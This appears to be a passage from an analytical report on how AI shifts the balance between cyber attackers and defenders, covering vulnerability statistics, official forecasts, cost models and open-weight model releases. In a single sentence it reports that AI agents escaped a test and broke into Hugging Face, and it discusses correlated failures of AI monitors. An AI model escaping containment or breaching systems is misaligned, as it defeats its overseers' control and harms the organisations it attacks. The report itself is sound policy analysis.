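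Deterrence is another possibility. Criminals may fear arrest, and governments may fear retaliation or prefer to save a good exploit for a crisis. Ransomware gangs raised their demands by almost half in 2025, which suggests that they aren't especially afraid. But exploits that a government is holding in reserve wouldn't appear in any of these datasets.

A shortage of criminals fits the figures better. Attackers ignore almost 99% of published flaws, so a lack of flaws probably isn't holding them back. A gang that can extort 20 companies a month and already has access to 100 gains nothing from access to 100 more. Attackers also seem to have limited capacity. In Verizon's data, the chance that they return to a known flaw falls by about half once they have left it alone for 30 days, and keeps falling after that. Verizon thinks this is because attackers can develop exploits and scan for only so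 many flaws at a time, and warns that AI could remove the limit. If AI agents also negotiated ransoms and moved the money, the unused access would become valuable.

Attacks may also have risen without appearing in the counts. The catalogs list flaws, not victims, so the PaperCut campaign, which had hundreds of victims, adds no more to them than a flaw used against one company. The largest datasets also end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Verizon's breaches stop in October 2025, DSIT's interviews in December 2025 and IBM's sample in February 2026. Resilience's claims run through June 2026, but they cover only one insurer's clients. When Verizon first reports on the summer of 2026, it will also have to separate any real increase from the effects of its expanded data collection.

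## Forecasts as AI agents scale

Most of the breach data ends before the strongest AI models appeared, so anyone planning for 2027 or 2028 has to rely on forecasts. The four views imply different forecasts. In the table, a tenfold increase in AI effort means a side gets ten times as much work for the same money. In the last column, both sides get this increase, but people still approve and install every fix.

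| View | Both sides' AI effort grows tenfold | Only the attacker's does | Number of systems doubles | Repair stays at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow focus favors the attacker | No change | Attack gains | Attack gains | Attack gains |
| Enough investment favors the defender | Attack gains first, defense later | Attack gains, unless defenders have fixed everything | Attack gains if the systems bring new code | Attack gains, up to a ceiling |
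| Neither side has a built-in advantage | Defenders pay slightly more | Defenders pay much more | No change unless the new systems are worth attacking | No change if both sides search faster |
| Repair speed decides | No change if repair speeds up too | Attack gains, mainly against fast patchers | Attack gains unless software installs the fixes | Attack gains most |

**If both sides grow tenfold**, the first view predicts no change, because only the ratio of budgets matters in the weakest-link game. In the zero-day model with ten flaws, increasing each side's effort from 0.3 to 3 units raises the expected number of zero-days from 0.3 to 2.1, while increasing it from 1 to 10 units cuts the number from 0.9 to zero. In the third view's example of the company with 20 valuable systems and 280 minor ones, if an attack costs $500 instead of $5,000, deterring every attack takes 230 units of protection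 instead of 19. Each unit costs a tenth as much, so the total cost rises by about a fifth. A team that could repair 60 flaws a week when 50 arrived can now repair 600 when 500 arrive, so it still keeps up.

**Only the attacker grows.** A defender that used to hold every target 95% of the time in the weakest-link game now does so 50% of the time. If the defender has found five of the ten flaws, an attacker who goes from 0.5 to 5 units expects 2.5 zero-days instead of 0.25, but a defender that has fixed all ten is still safe. The company with 20 valuable systems needs the same 230 units but pays the old price for each, so its bill is 12 times what it was. An attacker who builds an exploit in less than a day instead of a week can now beat a company that patches in two days. Companies that take 43 days to patch were already exposed.

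Doubling the number of systems cuts a 50% chance of successfully defending every target to 25%. If the new systems bring ten more flaws, 10 units of effort on each side leave five zero-days instead of none. More copies of the same software, however, add no flaws. Another 300 systems worth $2,000 each won't attract attackers while an attack costs $5,000, but they double the number of patches to install, which matters if people install them by hand.

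**Repair stays at human speed.** The defender's useful budget then grows less than the attacker's, which hurts the defender in the weakest-link game. If defenders can fix only five of ten flaws, the attacker's zero-days level off at five. In Majumdar and Chavan's race, if both sides search ten times faster, the effects cancel out even if repair is no faster. But if testers find 500 flaws a week and the team can repair only 60, the backlog reaches thousands within a year.

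The last column is closest to conditions in 2026, and the third and fourth views differ on it. Software makers have released record numbers of patches and customers install them slowly, but by early November experts still had not seen a matching rise in attacks. So far the evidence fits the third view better, though a delayed rise in attacks would support the fourth.

### Published forecasts

British officials expect many more attacks of familiar kinds. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain could within months see a sharper increase in cyber incidents than ever before (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne argued that AI can find and exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for years. As evidence he cited the number of fixes, including more than a thousand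 in the Linux kernel in one month, but that number measures how many flaws people are finding rather than how many incidents occur.

ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers such attacks likely by 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, gives a more specific version of this forecast, in which attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Known flaws usually have a fix or workaround, so this version assumes that defenders will be slow to apply them.

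NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If that is right, AI would change the budgets in the allocation games but not the objectives. Ransomware gangs would still treat victims as largely interchangeable, and spies would still want particular files.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on June 22, 2026. It predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defense in "months", "not years". It expects AI to improve defense "over time" and attackers to benefit from shorter gaps between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The agencies give no probability and don't define the transformation, so nobody could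 say for certain that the forecast was wrong.

In October 2025, Schneier and the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron made a more dramatic forecast. Their Schneier on Security essay, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, raises the possibility of a "singularity event" for attackers, in which their abilities grow faster than anyone can respond. It cites cases from that summer in which AI had automated whole attacks. It also sketches how defenders might adapt. AI would first help researchers find flaws, then do so as a routine service, then find and fix flaws before software is released. Finally, organizations would use AI to patch other companies' products without waiting for the maker to do it.

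In that last phase, a customer that writes its own patch wouldn't have to wait two weeks for the maker's, but it would still have to test and install the patch, and it might be liable if something broke. Schneier, Adkins and Evron call all of this speculation and give no dates.

### How earlier forecasts have done

The NCSC's older assessments are easier to score because they use British intelligence analysts' standard probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25–35%. The first two forecasts in the table come from the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), which had a two-year horizon. The others come from its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

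| Forecast | Implied probability | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | At least 95% | Unclear |
| The more advanced uses of AI in attacks won't arrive before 2025 | 65–75% | Apparently right |
| AI will further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use | At least 95% | Right for the fastest attacks |
| Nobody will develop fully automated, advanced attacks "to 2027" | 65–75% | In doubt |

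The first forecast is the hardest to check. The UK survey and the FBI's loss totals moved in opposite directions, and neither shows what would have happened without AI. According to the 2024 assessment, more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would be the sign that attackers had harnessed AI, but a change in the law or in the price of cryptocurrency could also lead to such attacks.

The 2024 assessment now looks too cautious about how much AI would help attackers move from machine to machine inside a network. It forecast minimal help for skilled groups and none for novices. By August 2025, Anthropic had caught someone using Claude to study networks, break in and collect passwords from victims, though one case can't show how much the typical criminal gained.

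Whether the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely has held up depends on what counts as one. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people still made four to six decisions, as the NCSC had expected. In 2026, AI agents completed AISI's hardest simulated network without human help, and agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has shown that a criminal or spy agency runs advanced attacks with no people involved, but the technical obstacle is mostly gone. A clear miss would not discredit the NCSC, because events that a forecaster calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten.

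### When offense compounds

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats AI capability as continuing to grow, while most forecasts treat it as a single jump. The paper distinguishes harm that an organization can reverse, such as a fraudulent payment that a bank recovers, from harm it can't. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper gives only their own views.

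Detection limits the reversible harm, but it has to keep up with the attacker. If the attacker's capability grows at a rate g, the amount of detection needed grows at the same rate. With a discount rate r (the rate at which future costs count for less), the total cost of detection is:

cost in the first year ÷ (r − g)

In their example, r is 10% and detection costs about 0.5 in the first year. The total cost is 5 if the attacker never improves, 10 if it improves by 5% a year, and 50 if it improves by 9%. At 10% or more, no finite budget is enough. A defender with a budget of 8 can keep up only with an attacker that improves by less than 3.75% a year.

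In the same example, removing a dangerous ability altogether costs 2 however fast the attacker improves, because nobody can misuse an ability that no longer exists. A bank could, for instance, take away an AI agent's power to make large transfers. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that offense compounds for the worst harms, and that prevention becomes more valuable as attackers improve. They acknowledge that the two costs are for different things, since detection limits reversible harm while removal prevents irreversible harm.

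Their cost formula keeps the price of detection fixed, and that assumption matters a great deal. If AI makes detection cheaper at a rate d, the total becomes:

cost in the first year ÷ (r − g + d)

When d equals g, the total stays at 5 however fast attackers improve. Offense therefore compounds in this part of the model only if attackers improve faster than detection gets cheaper. This is the Blotto result with growth rates in place of budgets.

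Many dangerous abilities are too useful to remove, so Nagaraj and Lee also model partial protection. The defender adds protection at a steady rate, and the attacker erodes it by finding new ways to do harm. With their numbers, protection grows while the attacker's capability is below 0.6 and shrinks above it. Protection also slows the growth of the attacker's capability, so the outcome depends on where each side starts. A defender who starts with a lot of protection against a weak attacker ends up almost completely safe, while one who starts late may never catch up.

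Protection reduces harm directly and, if attackers invest for profit, also gives them less reason to build capability. A measure that halves the harm each unit of capability can do also halves the amount of capability worth building, so total harm falls to a quarter of its previous level.

The model's weakest assumption is that detection cannot reduce irreversible harm. This is true of an instantaneous action, but a defender can often catch an intruder in the steps leading up to it. The model also uses illustrative numbers and includes only one attacker. Nagaraj and Lee say that the growth rate of attackers' capability determines which side of every threshold a system is on, and that nobody has measured this rate.

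Ten times as many defensive agents may not provide ten times as much defense, because monitors built on the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors cuts the variance of the error to 37% of a single monitor's, and averaging a thousand cuts it only to 30%. Adding a second, different model would reduce the variance more than adding the other 990 copies.

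### The years before old software is gone

AI may give defenders a long-run advantage, but they could still have several bad years first. In *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, the Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre expects AI to strengthen defenses eventually but to make attacks easier and faster in the near term. The main reason is that developers can use AI to improve new software before release, while old software stays in use with its flaws.

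Suppose each of the company's 300 systems has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, so it expects three a year. AI then cuts the risk to 0.1% for the 240 systems that the company can update, but raises it to 10% for the 60 that it can't. The company replaces 12 of the old systems each year:

| Year | Old systems left | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 48 | 5.1 |
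| 3 | 36 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.3 |

In this invented example, break-ins double at first, before an eventual tenfold improvement. The company has more break-ins each year than it would without AI for three years, and its cumulative total stays higher until the seventh. Isolating the old systems would help immediately. The Five Eyes agencies recommend doing so and replacing unsupported systems, which they call "strategic liabilities".

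The burden will also be uneven. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that don't. It gave only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defense by 2027. Factories and power stations are likely to lag behind longest because they rarely update their equipment.

### How long a head start lasts

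An AI company can give defenders a head start by restricting its strongest model to them. That head start ends when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported in June 2026 that the Five Eyes agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year. The agencies' published statement doesn't contain that prediction, but it has largely come true.

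Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. On November 4, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on several of AISI's simulated networks. This suggests the interval is roughly four to five months, but the estimate rests on one pair of models and one set of tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since done things that neither model could.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing cyberattack material from Kimi's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but if failures are partly due to chance, an attacker can try again. Anyone with the weights can also train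 the missing material back in, so removing it probably delays attackers by weeks rather than years.

Defenders repaired far too few flaws in those months. On November 2, two days before Kimi's weights came out, almost 4,500 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no patch. Even if only half of those needed fixing, maintainers would take almost two years to fix them at their average pace since May. A longer head start would help only if maintainers, and the people who install their patches, worked faster during it.

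### What a forecaster should track

Forecasts about software flaws and forecasts about harm need different evidence. AI has already increased the number of flaws that people find and fix. The harm from flaws is the number that attackers use, multiplied by the average number of victims per flaw and the average loss per victim. If gangs already have as many victims as they can handle, publishing more flaws may not increase harm. Harm could rise without any new flaws if AI agents took over ransom negotiations.

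The latest figures here come from sources already discussed, including Verizon, VulnCheck and the UK government's survey:

| Quantity | Latest figure | A rise would favor | Most useful for forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known exploited flaws that organizations fully fix | 26% | Defense | Flaws |
| Median time to a full fix | 43 days | Offense | Flaws |
| Time until an open-weight model matches a restricted one | 4–5 months | Defense | Flaws |
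| New flaws per scan of the same code, for equal effort | No consistent series | Offense | Flaws |
| Overlap between attackers' and defenders' discoveries | No good measurement | Defense | Flaws |
| Share of systems that can't accept updates | Varies by industry | Offense | Both |
| Share of published flaws that attackers use | 1.4% | Offense | Harm |
| Share of ransomware victims who pay | 31% | Offense | Harm |
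| Share of UK businesses hit by ransomware in a year | 1% | Offense | Harm |

The last row could provide a clear test of Horne's warning: whether the UK survey covering 2027 finds that ransomware hit more than 3% of businesses, the level in 2023 and 2024. Such a rise would be hard to dismiss as a change in reporting. If the survey shows no rise, spying or attacks on infrastructure may still have increased, because a survey of ordinary businesses would mostly miss them.
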